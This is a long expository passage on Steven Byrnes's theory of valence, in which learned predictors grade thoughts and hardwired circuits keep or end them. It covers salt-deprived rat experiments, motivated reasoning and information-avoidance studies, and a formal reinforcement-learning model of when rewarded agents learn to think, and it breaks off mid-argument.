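The gates in Soni and Frank's network control single items, such as a colour held in memory, while Steven Byrnes's theory is about whole thoughts, such as "I could open the window". He proposes that learned circuits grade each thought as it occurs, and simple inborn circuits turn the grades into one signal, which he calls valence, that keeps the thought going or ends it. Byrnes first published the theory in 2022 and last revised its central chapter in June 2026. He based it largely on other people's experiments and presents it as his own view, not as a consensus among neuroscientists.

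### A learned part and a hardwired part

Byrnes divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem, which he estimates makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain, learns from scratch during an animal's life. It includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. It builds a model of the world, produces plans and predicts how they will turn out. The Steering Subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, and genes determine most of its wiring. It runs innate reactions and monitors needs such as food, warmth and salt.

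As Byrnes points out in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 4. The “short-term predictor”*, a hardwired flinch works from birth, so an animal does not have to be hit in the face to acquire it. A learned predictor usually needs some bad experiences first, but it can learn to respond to things that did not exist when the hardwired circuits evolved, such as a letter from the tax office.

Some evidence supports this division. According to Asterisk, Fei Chen and colleagues found in 2023 that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. We would expect this variety if evolution had built many special-purpose circuits there and a more uniform learning machine elsewhere, but it could have other causes. Researchers have also found circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and lead the animal to seek company. These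 findings don't show that the hypothalamus or brainstem evaluates thoughts.

### How a thought gets its grade

Byrnes uses "thought" to mean whatever the cortex is doing at a given moment, including what a person sees, intends and imagines. The senses and existing knowledge limit what the next thought can be. For example, someone at a desk in Boston can't sincerely think that they are scuba diving off Madagascar. Many thoughts are still possible within these limits, and past reward affects which one the cortex produces.

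Perhaps hundreds or thousands of learned predictors then respond to the thought, each predicting a different signal from the hardwired circuits a fraction of a second ahead. One predicts a sweet taste, another goosebumps, another tears. They can use any activity in the cortex to make their predictions. If thoughts of kittens shivering in the rain have often come just before tears, the predictor for tears learns to respond to the neurons that represent those kittens, and then just imagining them can make a person cry.

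Byrnes calls the whole set of predictions a scorecard. He uses it to explain the earlier puzzle of how hardwired circuits can make a researcher feel ashamed in front of a scientist he admires. The predictor for tears, for example, always sends its output to the same hardwired circuits, whatever it has learned to respond to. Those circuits can therefore react suitably to a thought without decoding it.

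Laughter shows how an innate reaction could become attached to abstract ideas. Byrnes believes circuits in the hypothalamus trigger laughter when an otherwise safe animal detects mild signs of danger. Asterisk reports that researchers have found such circuits in tickled rats. A baby laughs at tickling or peekaboo. As the child grows, a predictor learns which more complicated situations lead to laughter, until even a joke about an awkward dinner can trigger it. The rat findings support the existence of the innate circuits, but the later learning is conjecture.

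The hardwired circuits combine the scorecard with their own information about pain, hunger and other needs. Their output includes hormones, reflexes and valence. If valence is very positive, the thought persists, grows stronger and can start a movement or lead to related thoughts. If it is very negative, the thought disappears and the cortex produces another, partly at random.

Valence also affects learning. The predictors change to match what the hardwired circuits did, while the cortex learns to produce thoughts with higher valence and to predict the next sensory input. Byrnes argues that producing thoughts and grading them need separate learning rules. If the rule that improves thoughts could also change their grades, the quickest way to raise the grades would be to give every thought the highest grade.

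In reinforcement learning terms, the cortex is roughly an actor with a model of the world, and the predictor of valence is the critic. Valence resembles both a reward and the critic's prediction but is not the same as either. It can come straight from an innate reaction such as pain, as a reward can, or depend on what is expected to happen later, as the critic's prediction does. The thought of walking to a shop for sweets can therefore be motivating before any sweets arrive.

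Predictors that look only a fraction of a second ahead can still help anticipate events much later. *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 5. The “long-term predictor”, and TD learning* describes how a loop between a predictor and a hardwired circuit could signal that a meal is likely within ten minutes. Until an innate trigger occurs, such as the taste of food, the circuit returns the predictor's own output as if it were the correct answer. The predictor therefore learns from what it predicts a moment later, much as the critic does in Sutton and Barto's rule.

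### The Dead Sea salt experiment

The hardwired circuits can contribute to the choice of thoughts only if they sometimes return something other than the learned prediction. Byrnes's main example of this is the experiment on salt-deprived rats mentioned earlier, from Robinson and Berridge's *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”* (2013).

Twelve rats received salty liquid through tubes into their mouths, because rats will not usually drink anything so salty. It contained 9 per cent sodium chloride, about three times as much as seawater and the same as the Dead Sea. Before each delivery, a metal lever came out of the wall and a sound played. Another lever signalled sugar water, and a third signalled nothing. The liquids arrived whatever the rats did. After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever, but they turned away from the salt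 lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

The researchers then injected the rats with two drugs that mimic severe salt deficiency, which these rats had never experienced. The next day the salt lever came out again, but without any liquid. The rats went to it on its first appearance and within seconds were sniffing, grasping and nibbling it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They were no more attracted to the sugar lever than before and still ignored the lever that signalled nothing, so they had not simply become more excitable.

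When the rats received the liquid again later that day, they seemed to enjoy it, but this did not make the lever more attractive. After the rats had free access to salt for five days, the lever lost most of its appeal, although they had not tasted such strong salt again.

Twelve rats is a small group, but nearly all of them changed in the same way, and the change was large. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that practice with the sugar lever may have made it easier for the rats to find another lever attractive.

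### How present need could reverse a learned value

Robinson and Berridge explain the reversal with a formula from Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*. In simplified form, it is:

attractiveness of the cue now = r + log κ + γV(s′)

Here r is the value the animal has learned, κ represents its present bodily state, and γV(s′) is the discounted value of what comes later. If the state is the same as during training, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the learned value doesn't change. Suppose r is −2 and nothing comes later. If salt deprivation raises κ to 20, the natural logarithm of κ is about 3, and the cue's value rises to about +1 without the animal having to taste the salt again.

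If κ were the same for every cue, the sugar lever should have become more attractive too. Robinson and Berridge therefore add that the salt lever must bring back a memory of saltiness itself, separate from the memory that the taste was unpleasant. In Byrnes's model, a predictor of salty taste does this job. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, Byrnes (2024) suggests that the scorecard was the same before and after the injections, and that the hardwired circuits responded to it differently:

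| | Enough salt in the body | Too little salt in the body |
|---|---|---|
| Learned prediction of valence | Bad | Bad |
| Learned prediction of taste | Very salty | Very salty |
| Valence set by the hardwired circuits | Bad (they accept the prediction) | Good (they override it) |

Byrnes suspects that the brain does not switch cleanly between accepting and overriding but mixes the two, perhaps in a weighted average:

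valence = w × predicted valence + (1 − w) × innate estimate

Suppose the prediction is −5 and the innate estimate for a salt-deprived animal is +8. With a weight w of 0.9 on the prediction, valence is −3.7 and the rat stays away. With a weight of 0.2 it is +5.4 and the rat approaches. (These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the weights.)

### Why thirsty rats failed to adjust

Other rats have failed a test that looks similar. In experiments by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and to pull a chain for food pellets. The researchers then made them thirsty instead of hungry and disconnected the lever and chain. The rats pressed the lever no more than they pulled the chain, although only the lever had given them a drink. Rats that had previously received both sugar water and pellets while thirsty did favour the lever.

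Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson found a similar effect when thirst decreased (*Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, 1992). Rats trained to work for a drink while very thirsty worked less when they were less thirsty, but only if they had already tried the drink in that milder state.

Byrnes thinks timing explains the difference. The salt arrived as soon as the lever went back into the wall, whereas the thirsty rats had to press a lever, walk to a dispenser and open its flap. On his account, predictions of bodily events such as a taste fade after a few seconds or a few extra steps, while predictions of valence extend much further ahead. So when a thirsty rat looked at the lever, its hardwired circuits would receive no sign that a drink was coming, and would use a learned valence that didn't reflect its thirst.

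He supports this with a detail from one of Balleine's experiments. Rats that had learned to press a lever for food while hungry kept pressing it often when they were full, but they no longer opened the flap in front of the food. Only the last step adjusted immediately to their needs. The smell of food behind the flap could have caused this difference, but in a later experiment designed to examine the difference, rats also needed less new experience to adjust actions closer to the food.

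Dickinson once had a similar experience. On holiday in Sicily, he ate watermelon in the afternoon and was sick that evening after drinking too much wine. The next morning he happily set off for more watermelon and felt ill only when he got close to the stalls. Byrnes wrote in January 2026 that he had oversimplified this example. After gagging on the fruit, Dickinson would probably have felt nauseated just thinking about it, so some bodily predictions in people must extend more than a few seconds ahead.

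A 1983 experiment by Dickinson and colleagues suggests that valence can also favour an action that has no connection with the outcome. In a simplified version, some rats pressed a lever to get salty water and got plain water without doing anything. The others pressed for plain water and got salty water without doing anything. When the researchers deprived the rats of salt and disconnected the lever, both groups pressed it equally often, and rats that had tasted more salt in the cage pressed it more. Byrnes's explanation is that being in the cage made the rats expect salt, which raised the valence of any action they thought of, whether or not it would help, and pressing the lever was an obvious one to think of.

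Byrnes is also unsure that the salt experiment shows an override at all. The rats had probably been slightly short of salt at times and had eaten slightly salty food, so their learned predictor might have worked out that salt is good when the body lacks it. Thirsty rats may have generalised similarly when experimenters used weaker sugar water. They adjusted at once, perhaps because it tasted like the ordinary water they had drunk all their lives. Byrnes still considers an override more likely. An experimenter could test this by controlling the salt in a rat's diet from birth.

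### One thought after another

Byrnes imagines a fish swimming left through a kelp forest towards its home cave. It sees an opening on the right that leads to a reef where it often feeds. For perhaps a quarter of a second, its thought changes to swimming right to the reef. If this new thought has a lower valence than the old one, the old one returns and the fish continues to its cave, perhaps after a slight twitch to the right. If the new thought has a higher valence, it persists and the fish turns.

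The fish considers its options one at a time because, in Byrnes's view, a thought is a pattern across most of the cortex. "I will go to the café" and "I will go to the gym" are different patterns in many of the same neurons, so they cannot both be fully active at once. Some comparison still happens in parallel. Small groups of neurons may begin to form a rival pattern, which either dies out or spreads until it replaces the current thought.

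The finding that activity in rats' hippocampus alternated between representing the left and right paths fits this account well. It shows that an animal's brain can represent options one after another, but not that a drop in valence ended each representation. The pruning experiments by Huys and colleagues come closer to showing this. People's choices suggested that they abandoned a line of thought when it reached a large loss, though the researchers did not observe the thoughts themselves.

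Byrnes compares the process to the swimming and tumbling of the bacteria described earlier. The comparison shows that the signal only needs to indicate "better" or "worse", as long as something else supplies new directions to try. Byrnes guesses that valence descends from a similar signal in worm-like animals 600 million years ago.

The analogy makes thinking seem more random than it is in Byrnes's theory. A person's next thought draws on everything they know, but a bacterium's next direction does not depend on experience. The bacterium also responds to a change that has already happened, whereas valence can depend on an imagined future. Unlike the fish, the bacterium does not return to its previous course after a bad turn.

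The cortex can also replace part of a thought. If someone likes the idea of a holiday by the sea but not the long drive, they may keep the idea of the holiday and start thinking about going by train. Byrnes believes the brain has a mechanism for discarding the bad parts of a thought and keeping the good ones. This mechanism needs more than a single number for the whole thought, because that number does not identify the bad part. Byrnes does not explain in detail where the extra information comes from.

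### Motivating is not the same as pleasant

Byrnes uses "valence" to mean how motivating a thought is, whereas in everyday psychology it often means how pleasant something feels. In *[Valence series] 1. Introduction*, Byrnes (2023) gives the example of someone who is cold and goes upstairs for a sweater. Climbing the stairs isn't enjoyable, but the thought "I'm getting a sweater" has positive valence because it includes the result. Someone enjoying a back massage also has a thought with positive valence, because something good is happening now.

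A thought can likewise have negative valence without being unpleasant. A student working on an equation might consider subtracting 3 from both sides, see that it won't help, and drop the idea without any distress.

Valence belongs to a thought about an activity, not to the activity itself. Going to the gym may appeal to someone when they think of it as keeping a New Year's resolution, then put them off a minute later when they think of the noise and the smell. A shift in attention can therefore change the valence of a plan even when the plan stays the same.

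The distinction between motivation and pleasure resembles Berridge's between "wanting" and "liking". The salt experiment is poor evidence for separating them, because both changed. While the lever was out, before any liquid had arrived, most of the salt-deprived rats made the mouth movements that go with pleasant tastes. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018) describes an older idea consistent with this, that bodily need can make both a reward and its cues more attractive.

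Anxious thoughts are harder to explain. If negative valence ends a thought, people should not spend hours on worries they want to be rid of. Byrnes replies that a separate mechanism, involuntary attention, holds such thoughts in place, as an itch keeps drawing attention. That is plausible, but the same reply could be used to explain away any bad thought that persists. To prevent this, researchers would need evidence of involuntary attention other than the thought's persistence despite negative valence.

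### A teacher, two gears and two rivals

Asterisk describes the hardwired part as a teacher that evolution built into the same brain as the learner. Songbirds offer a possible example. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises, and its dopamine neurons signal whether each note came closer to the remembered song than expected. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the correction largely stops. As Byrnes's theory requires, this reward signal depends on a learned memory and the social setting, not just on an event in the outside world.

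However, a teacher normally understands the lesson better than the pupil, whereas the hardwired circuits don't understand anything about scientists, watermelons or the future. Whenever they accept a prediction from the learned part, they send that same prediction back. The word "teacher" also suggests slow improvement, but in Byrnes's model valence ends or prolongs a thought immediately.

Byrnes prefers to think of the two subsystems as gears in one machine. In his theory, the cortex could predict events without the hardwired part but would have no basis for favouring one plan over another, and the hardwired part would have no plans to evaluate without the cortex. His example is someone who considers surgery to change their own hypothalamus. If the scorecard for that idea is good enough, the hypothalamus and brainstem will give it positive valence. They do not block the idea, because they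 contain no representation of what the surgery would do to them.

The gear analogy conveys this dependence well. But unlike a fixed gear ratio, the connection between the subsystems changes with learning and with the state of the body, as when the same lever produced the opposite response a day later.

Byrnes uses this model to argue that all of a person's desires come ultimately from innate drives. He is arguing against a more familiar picture, in which the learned part of the brain contains a person's true values and the hardwired part contains crude urges that fight against them. On that picture, when someone goes on hunger strike for political freedom, the desire for freedom comes from the cortex and the desire for food comes from the brainstem. Byrnes traces both desires to innate drives. If the striker says they want freedom because it leads to something else, one can ask why they want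 that, and so on until something simply feels good or bad.

This argument shows that a person's values have to start somewhere, but not that they all start in the hypothalamus and brainstem. Byrnes also points to groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control parenting and other social behaviour. These cells suggest that the hardwired part produces more than selfish urges, though parental care in a mouse is very different from a hunger strike.

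The picture of two rivals does reflect a real asymmetry. The hunger striker may plan ways to resist food but is unlikely to plan carefully how to weaken their own resolve. Byrnes's explanation is that planning to control oneself involves thinking about oneself, which people closely associate with how they look to others. Such thoughts bring in social drives like pride, which usually favour the strike. Planning therefore helps the desire for freedom more than the desire for food, even though both come from the same hardwired part of the brain.

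### Does the brain have such a signal?

Byrnes says it should feel almost tautological that "we do things exactly when they're positive-valence". If someone goes to the dentist despite dreading it, Byrnes infers that something about the visit, such as getting it over with, made the overall thought motivating. No choice a person makes could count against this claim, and critics made much the same complaint about Thorndike's law of effect.

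Byrnes replies that this part of the theory is a definition. The factual claim is that the brain has one signal, valence, that can strengthen a thought or discard it, and he accepts that someone could reasonably deny this. He rejects the looser, more easily defended readings that valence is just a name for whichever thought wins a competition, or that it is spread across many brain systems. Many systems help determine valence, but he expects it to travel as electrical impulses along specific nerve fibres that anatomists already know. He would be wrong if thoughts turned out to replace one another without such a signal.

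Byrnes thinks that in very simple animals, valence is essentially the combined firing of a group of dopamine neurons, and that this is roughly true of mammals too, with many qualifications. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) offers some support. When rats with normal salt levels tasted salty water, dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area were less active than usual. After the rats were deprived of salt, the same taste produced larger peaks in activity than the researchers had earlier seen with sugar.

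The rats in that experiment were tasting salt, so the result doesn't show what dopamine does when an animal only thinks of salt. *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors in a common framework* provides slightly more relevant evidence. Fourteen rats learned that one cue went with another, and only later that the second cue led to a reward. The first cue had never come before a reward, so it had no cached value, but the dopamine neurons responded to the value the rats could infer for it. A signal that grades thoughts would need to use inference in this way.

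Neither experiment distinguishes Byrnes's theory from other theories. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) models the effect of salt deprivation on dopamine by giving an ordinary reinforcement learning agent a measure of how far its body is from balance. This model does not need hundreds of separate predictors.

Valence also doesn't match the prediction errors that many dopamine neurons signal, which shrink as a reward becomes expected. A person who fully expects to enjoy dinner should still find the thought of dinner motivating and keep it in mind all the way to the restaurant. If dopamine carries valence, something must sustain the thought after the surprise has passed.

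It is also unclear how valence reaches the cortex. In Byrnes's theory, it has to arrive both as a control signal that can end a thought and as a sensation that a person can notice, remember and imagine. The loops through the basal ganglia could carry the control signal, but in the models of working memory described earlier, dopamine mainly trains the gates over many trials, while valence has to end a thought within a fraction of a second. Byrnes has said that he has his own ideas about what the basal ganglia do but would rather not go into them. He deleted an account of these loops from an earlier version of his chapter because he had come to think it was mostly wrong.

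## How a drive becomes a plan, and how wants bias reasoning

In Byrnes's theory, valence keeps or ends a thought within a fraction of a second, yet people can spend a week arranging to have a particular cake on their birthday. To explain how one leads to the other, he uses prinsesstårta, a Swedish cake that he supposes he tasted two years ago and has wanted ever since. He chose a cake because the innate circuits behind that desire are fairly simple. (He also sometimes wants to do a silly dance in front of a mirror, and says science can't yet explain which innate circuits lie behind that.)

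### From a bite to a plan

Before the first bite, Byrnes's cortex already had a model of the world that included cakes, bakeries and eating. It had built this model by predicting what he would see, hear and feel, and correcting its mistakes. This kind of learning doesn't require reward, because each prediction can be checked against what happens. If asked, he would have said the cake would be delicious, but his learned predictors, which he can't control directly, predicted only a mild reaction.

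When he bit into the cake, signals from his tongue went both to the cortex, which learned how the cake tastes, and to the brainstem, where hardwired circuits responded with saliva, hormones, a change in heart rate and high valence. The predictors had predicted less, so they adjusted. From then on, they predicted high valence for any thought that included eating prinsesstårta.

Reward has now changed how he responds to certain thoughts, but he won't have an explicit goal until he uses the idea of eating the cake to choose actions, such as phoning a bakery or dropping hints to his family. The reward could have this effect without him wanting this cake beforehand, and a pleasant memory of it doesn't guide any choice.

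Byrnes thinks a pleasant idea can lead to a phone call rather than more daydreaming because the predictors learn, very early in life, which kinds of thought tend to come before good events. An idle thought about a treat sometimes leads to a search for ways to get it, then to a workable plan, and then to the treat. The predictors learn to give higher valence to thoughts that are closer to the treat in this sequence.

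As a rough illustration, suppose that eating the cake is worth 8, and that an idle thought leads to a possible plan, a plan to a decision, and a decision to eating the cake, each half the time. The decision is worth 4, the plan 2, and the idle thought 1. Moving from the idle thought to the plan raises valence and drifting back lowers it, so the plan tends to stay in mind. Because the predictors learned this pattern from earlier experience, one bite of a new cake can make all these thoughts about it appealing at once.

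The result behaves like an explicit goal. If the bakery closes, Byrnes can see that phoning it will no longer bring him cake, so the plan loses its appeal before he makes a wasted call. The cake's value is still cached from one bite two years ago, and the goal comes from combining that value with knowledge of how to get the cake. So reward can steer thought before there is a goal, and it can also help produce one.

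The plan can survive a temporary loss of appetite. Suppose Byrnes feels sick on the day he has to order next week's cake. One of his predictors signals that the call may lead to eating, and the hardwired circuits make the idea feel slightly repellent. He may order anyway, because the learned valence is strong enough or because a different thought, that he is someone who plans sensibly, has its own valence.

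Byrnes admits he has no rigorous model of this step. He used to suggest that the more realistic a thought is, the more strongly it activates the idea of eating the cake. A reader objected that vividly imagining a mouthful should activate that idea more than looking for a cash machine to pay for the ingredients, although looking for the cash machine is more likely to lead to cake. In January 2026 Byrnes stopped committing to that explanation, and he now says only that some signals in the cortex distinguish workable plans from fantasies and that the predictors learn to use them. Such signals probably exist, since people can usually tell whether they are planning or daydreaming, but his account of planning depends on them and does not specify what they are.

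The essay *social agency* explains the phone call differently. Its author also enjoys cake but has never thought of ordering food a week ahead, and suspects that Byrnes picked up the habit from other people. The cake arrives a week after the call, so reward could hardly have taught him the link between them directly, but Byrnes's account doesn't require that, because he could know that bakeries supply what people order. Other people may have given him the idea of ordering ahead, and valence may still determine whether he acts on it. The two explanations differ more clearly when the usual method fails, because a planner should then look for another way, even one they have never seen anyone use, while someone who only follows a custom should be stuck.

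### How an aim keeps a search going

Often people know what they want but not how to get it. In *[Valence series] 3. Valence & Beliefs*, Byrnes imagines trying to open a coconut without knowing how. He keeps the end of a plan in mind, "and then the coconut is open", and searches for a beginning that could plausibly lead there. The ideas he tries may not be attractive in themselves, but he keeps going because every thought in the search includes the open coconut and gains some of its appeal.

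This depends on a rule that Byrnes sets out in *[Valence series] 2. Valence & Normativity*. He treats a thought as a combination of smaller parts, whose valences roughly add up, with more weight on the parts that get more attention. If the weights are equal, the rule for brainstorming is:

valence of the thought = valence of the aim + valence of the idea being tried

The following numbers are invented.

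| Aim kept in mind | Idea being tried | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fetch a hammer from the cold garage (−2) | −2 | The person drops the idea |
| "And then the coconut is open" (+5) | Fetch a hammer from the cold garage (−2) | +3 | The search goes on |
| "And then my design fails" (−6) | Rain gets into the battery case (+1) | −5 | The designer stops looking |
| "And then their design fails" (+4) | Rain gets into the battery case (+1) | +5 | The search goes on |

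A designer who finds a fault faces embarrassment and more work, so the thought of failure makes even an interesting idea about rain unappealing. This is why organisations sometimes give the job to a "red team", a separate group whose members want to find faults. Byrnes also suggests that people can get better at checking their own work by learning to mind less about being wrong and by taking pride in being someone who checks. If the first changes the valence of failure from −6 to −3 and the second adds 4, the total for the rain idea becomes +2, and the designer keeps looking.

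The addition rule has awkward exceptions. People who hate traffic like the thought of avoiding it, although traffic is part of that thought. Byrnes replies that they are probably imagining the clear road. People may also enjoy the thought of an enemy's defeat. Byrnes says that hardwired circuits override the learned prediction in this case, and that the rule applies only to the learned prediction. Each reply is reasonable, but allowing several kinds of exception makes the rule hard to refute. Byrnes says that little else in his theory of valence depends on the rule, and that his account of brainstorming would still work if valence were only approximately additive in some circumstances.

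The pruning task described earlier could test this idea. If people keep a large gain in mind while they plan, its appeal should make them less likely to abandon a path that reaches it through a large loss.

### Why pleasant distractions don't always win

If the mind favours thoughts with higher valence, it is puzzling that people finish what they start. One reader asked Byrnes why someone thinking idly about cake wouldn't switch to the thought of lying under a weighted blanket, then to another pleasant thought, and never act on any of them.

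Byrnes partly accepts the point. A chance to get under the blanket right now may well beat a vague thought of cake, especially for someone who is tired and not hungry. But he thinks few pleasures hold the mind for long. Getting under the blanket feels good for a moment, and then the mind wanders, so the blanket is less of a distraction from the cake than it seems. The current thought also affects which thought comes next, so someone thinking about bakeries is more likely to think of a phone number than of a blanket. And as long as the cake stays in mind as a goal, it adds valence to thoughts about getting cake but not to thoughts about blankets.

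In the earlier example, an idle thought of cake had a valence of 1 and a possible plan to buy one had a valence of 2. An idle thought of the blanket with a valence of 1.5 would displace the idle thought of cake but not the plan, so plans should be easiest to derail while they are still vague. These differences in valence help explain how a plan lasts for the next minute, but they are less able to explain how it lasts overnight. To order a cake next week, Byrnes has to think of it again after hours of thinking about other things, and valence can't favour a thought that has not come back to mind.

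### How wants get past the evidence

People can't believe something just because they want it to be true. Someone who opens an empty wallet sees that it is empty, however much they hoped for cash. In Byrnes's theory, reward plays no part in this kind of correction, but wants can affect what reaches the senses. A person who would like to believe that a political group is violent can search for stories about its violence, read the top 50 and avoid thinking about how they chose them. Their belief then follows from what they read, which covers only one side.

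People's wants can bias their reasoning even when they don't set out to deceive themselves. They know from experience that a good argument against a view may make them doubt it. If they dread that doubt, perhaps because their friends would think less of them, reading the argument becomes unappealing too. Byrnes expects less bias when mistakes have quick and obvious bad consequences. Most people are honest with themselves about whether they packed an umbrella, because they will get wet if they are wrong, but someone can hold a mistaken political view for life without directly suffering for it.

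There is good evidence that being able to choose what to look at contributes to biased reasoning. In *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs*, people who had chosen between options they saw went on to gather more information about the one they had chosen, especially if they were confident. They tended to stick with it even when it was wrong. The effect disappeared when the experimenters controlled what people saw. However, these people were favouring an earlier choice and may not have hoped for a particular answer.

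### Paying not to know

In *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information*, Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues tested whether people avoid bad news even when it has no practical consequences. They asked 498 people to identify emotions in photographs of faces, then showed each person two possible scores, one of which was real. To find out which, people had to do a dull, unpaid three-minute task. The share who started it was 66.3 per cent when both scores were above average and 46.4 per cent when both were below.

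Nearly everyone who could expect only good news had taken an easy version of the test, and nearly everyone who could expect only bad news had taken a hard one, so frustration with the hard version might explain some of the difference. Almost half of the people facing only bad news still wanted to know, which suggests that curiosity can outweigh reluctance.

Golman and colleagues explain avoidance in terms of attention. Suppose an employee thinks her annual review is equally likely to be terrible, which she would value at −10, or adequate, at 0. If reading the review makes her think about it twice as much, those values become −20 and 0, and the average falls from −5 to −10, so she would rather not read it. If the possibilities were excellent (+10) and adequate (0), reading would raise the average from 5 to 10. In their account, the employee compares two possible futures. Byrnes has a similar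 idea, that people avoid thoughts with negative valence, but in his theory she may just lose interest in reading the review. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

People also avoid information that could matter to their health. In *Fantasy and Dread*, Ganguly and Tasoff offered people tests for two herpes viruses, HSV-1 and the more feared HSV-2. The broadcaster KPBS (2014) reports that the researchers drew blood from all the students who took part, so nobody could avoid the blood draw by refusing a test. The researchers promised to keep the results confidential, and anyone who refused had to pay $10. Five per cent still avoided the HSV-1 test, and three times as many avoided the HSV-2 test.

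Most of the students chose to be tested, but avoidance can be more common elsewhere. The Max Planck Society's *One in three people avoid information about their own health* (2025) describes an analysis of 92 studies with 564,497 participants, in which about a third avoided medical information. Some of their reasons, such as feeling overwhelmed, fit Byrnes's account. Others, such as low trust in the medical system, could lead someone to avoid a test even if they didn't mind thinking about the result.

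### Looking until the news is good

Wants can also make people search for longer. In an experiment in *Fishing for Good News* (Chen and Heese, 2026), people chose between two options, one of which would reduce another person's payment. They could collect free clues about which option was harmful for as long as they liked. Some people would earn more from one of the options. These people were more likely to stop collecting clues when the clues suggested that the profitable option was harmless, and more likely to continue when the clues suggested it was harmful.

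The experimenters told people the exact probabilities after each clue, so there was little room to misread the evidence, but the selfish motive still affected how long people searched. Chen and Heese found no evidence that this left the other person worse off, perhaps because the extra searching after bad news helped people avoid doing harm.

Byrnes's model can explain the longer search, since "and then it turns out to be harmless" is an attractive aim to keep in mind. But the model also implies that people should avoid unwelcome news. A researcher would need to know which aim someone has in mind to predict whether they will keep looking or turn away.

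Gesiarz, Cahill and Sharot (2019), in *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation*, found that wants may also affect how people weigh what they see. They asked 84 people to watch televisions and telephones pass along a conveyor belt and judge whether they were in a television factory or a telephone factory. Each kind of factory sometimes made the other product. People had "invested" in one kind, so they gained points for being in it and lost points for being in the other, whatever they answered. A correct answer earned an extra reward, so people had no reason to give the answer they hoped was true.

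Even so, they looked at fewer items before deciding they were in the factory they wanted. They mistook 31 per cent of the unwelcome factories for welcome ones, but only 25 per cent of the welcome factories for unwelcome ones.

Byrnes's account predicts this early stopping. But in the model that best fitted people's decisions, they also leaned slightly towards the welcome answer before they saw anything, and built up evidence faster when they were in the welcome factory. Gesiarz and colleagues conclude that people gave more weight to welcome evidence, and a second experiment with 92 people produced the same pattern. Such weighting would be a problem for a theory in which wants affect only what people look at and for how long. People might have paid more attention to the welcome items, though, which would fit Byrnes's account. He also allows for another influence, because he thinks people sense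 valence much as they sense hunger, and so can treat feeling good about something as evidence about it. Someone who likes a colleague, for example, may find it hard to judge the colleague's dancing by skill alone.

### Worry that nobody wants

Byrnes claims that an appealing answer is what keeps a search going, as in brainstorming, but he accepts a counterexample. A parent whose child has missed a curfew imagines an injury, then an arrest, then a murder. If the claim held here, the parent would stop at once, because every answer is dreadful.

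His explanation is involuntary attention, which he compares to an itch. He thinks it works without valence and limits which thoughts are possible. Negative valence may end one anxious thought, but the next will be about the same anxiety, and if few thoughts fit, the same one may return. In April 2026 he compared anxiety more closely to the reflex that makes people turn towards a sudden noise. He suggests that in intense anxiety an inner version of this reflex may occur several times a second, each time with a burst of negative valence.

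Itches and sudden noises hold people's attention against their will, so Byrnes did not invent involuntary attention to save his theory. It is less clear whether such attention also explains worry. In the capture experiments, previously rewarded colours also drew attention against people's aims, but past reward caused this, so the experiments are weak evidence for a mechanism that bypasses reward.

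*Under Threat, Weaker Evidence Is Required to Reach Undesirable Conclusions* reports that, in the factory game, people under threat needed weaker evidence than a control group to conclude that they were in the unwelcome factory, but equally strong evidence to conclude that they were in the welcome one. Anxiety could cause this by repeatedly drawing attention to bad signs. It could also make people more cautious, so that they would rather raise a false alarm than miss a real danger.

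Byrnes's theory can also explain the parent's worry without involuntary attention. He says that the parent is probably searching for ways to keep the child safe. That aim has positive valence, so it could sustain the search just as the thought of an open coconut does. If the parent had stopped worrying, the theory could have explained that too, because negative valence can end a thought. For now, involuntary attention protects the theory from a counterexample more than it supports the theory.

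A parent whose child is missing may keep worrying because of the bodily feeling of anxiety or because of the hope of finding the child. Researchers could test these explanations against each other with a drug that calms the body. If the bodily feeling sustains the worry, the drug should weaken it while the child is still missing. If hope sustains it, the calmer parent should keep thinking about where the child might be until there is nothing left to try.

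## A formal model of when rewarded agents learn to think

It is hard to find out what keeps a worried parent thinking about a missing child, but the designer of an artificial agent can specify exactly what counts as a thought and what reward can change. In *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, Hanna and Corrado (2025) asked when reward alone will teach such an agent to think. "Model-free" means that the agent learns which actions pay off without learning to predict how the world will respond, so it can't look ahead. It seems odd that a model-free agent would ever learn to think, because a thought earns no reward and doesn't change the world.

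### Adding thoughts to a decision process

Engineers usually describe a reinforcement learning problem as a Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action. The value of a state is the reward still to come if the agent follows its policy, discounted by γ as before.

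Hanna and Corrado add an inner state, called a thought state, and a set of thought actions that can change it. They call the result a thought MDP. At each step the agent either acts on the world or thinks. If it acts, the world may change and a reward may arrive, but the thought state stays the same. If it thinks, the thought state changes, the world stays the same and the reward is zero. Thinking still takes a step, so it delays any later reward.

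The inner state matters only because the policy depends on it. In a stuffy room, an agent might walk to the latch if its inner state is "window" and to the fridge if its inner state is "lunch". One policy can therefore contain several sub-policies, and a thought switches the agent from one to another. The inner state doesn't have to resemble a picture or a sentence.

The analysis assumes that a given thought in a given situation always has the same effect, that no reward is negative, and that the agent can always reach some positive reward.

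### Why an optimal agent never thinks

Suppose the best possible policy thinks k times in some situation and then acts, and that its value when it acts is V. Before the first thought, its value is only γᵏV, because the reward is k steps further away. The thoughts don't change the world, so another policy could take the same actions without thinking first, and its value would be V from the start. Since V is positive and γ is less than 1, V is greater than γᵏV, so the policy that thinks can't be the best one. With γ = 0.9, thinking twice would reduce the value by 19 per cent.

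The proof relies on the optimal policy storing the right action for every situation, so there is nothing left to work out. An agent that is still learning stores the wrong action for many situations.

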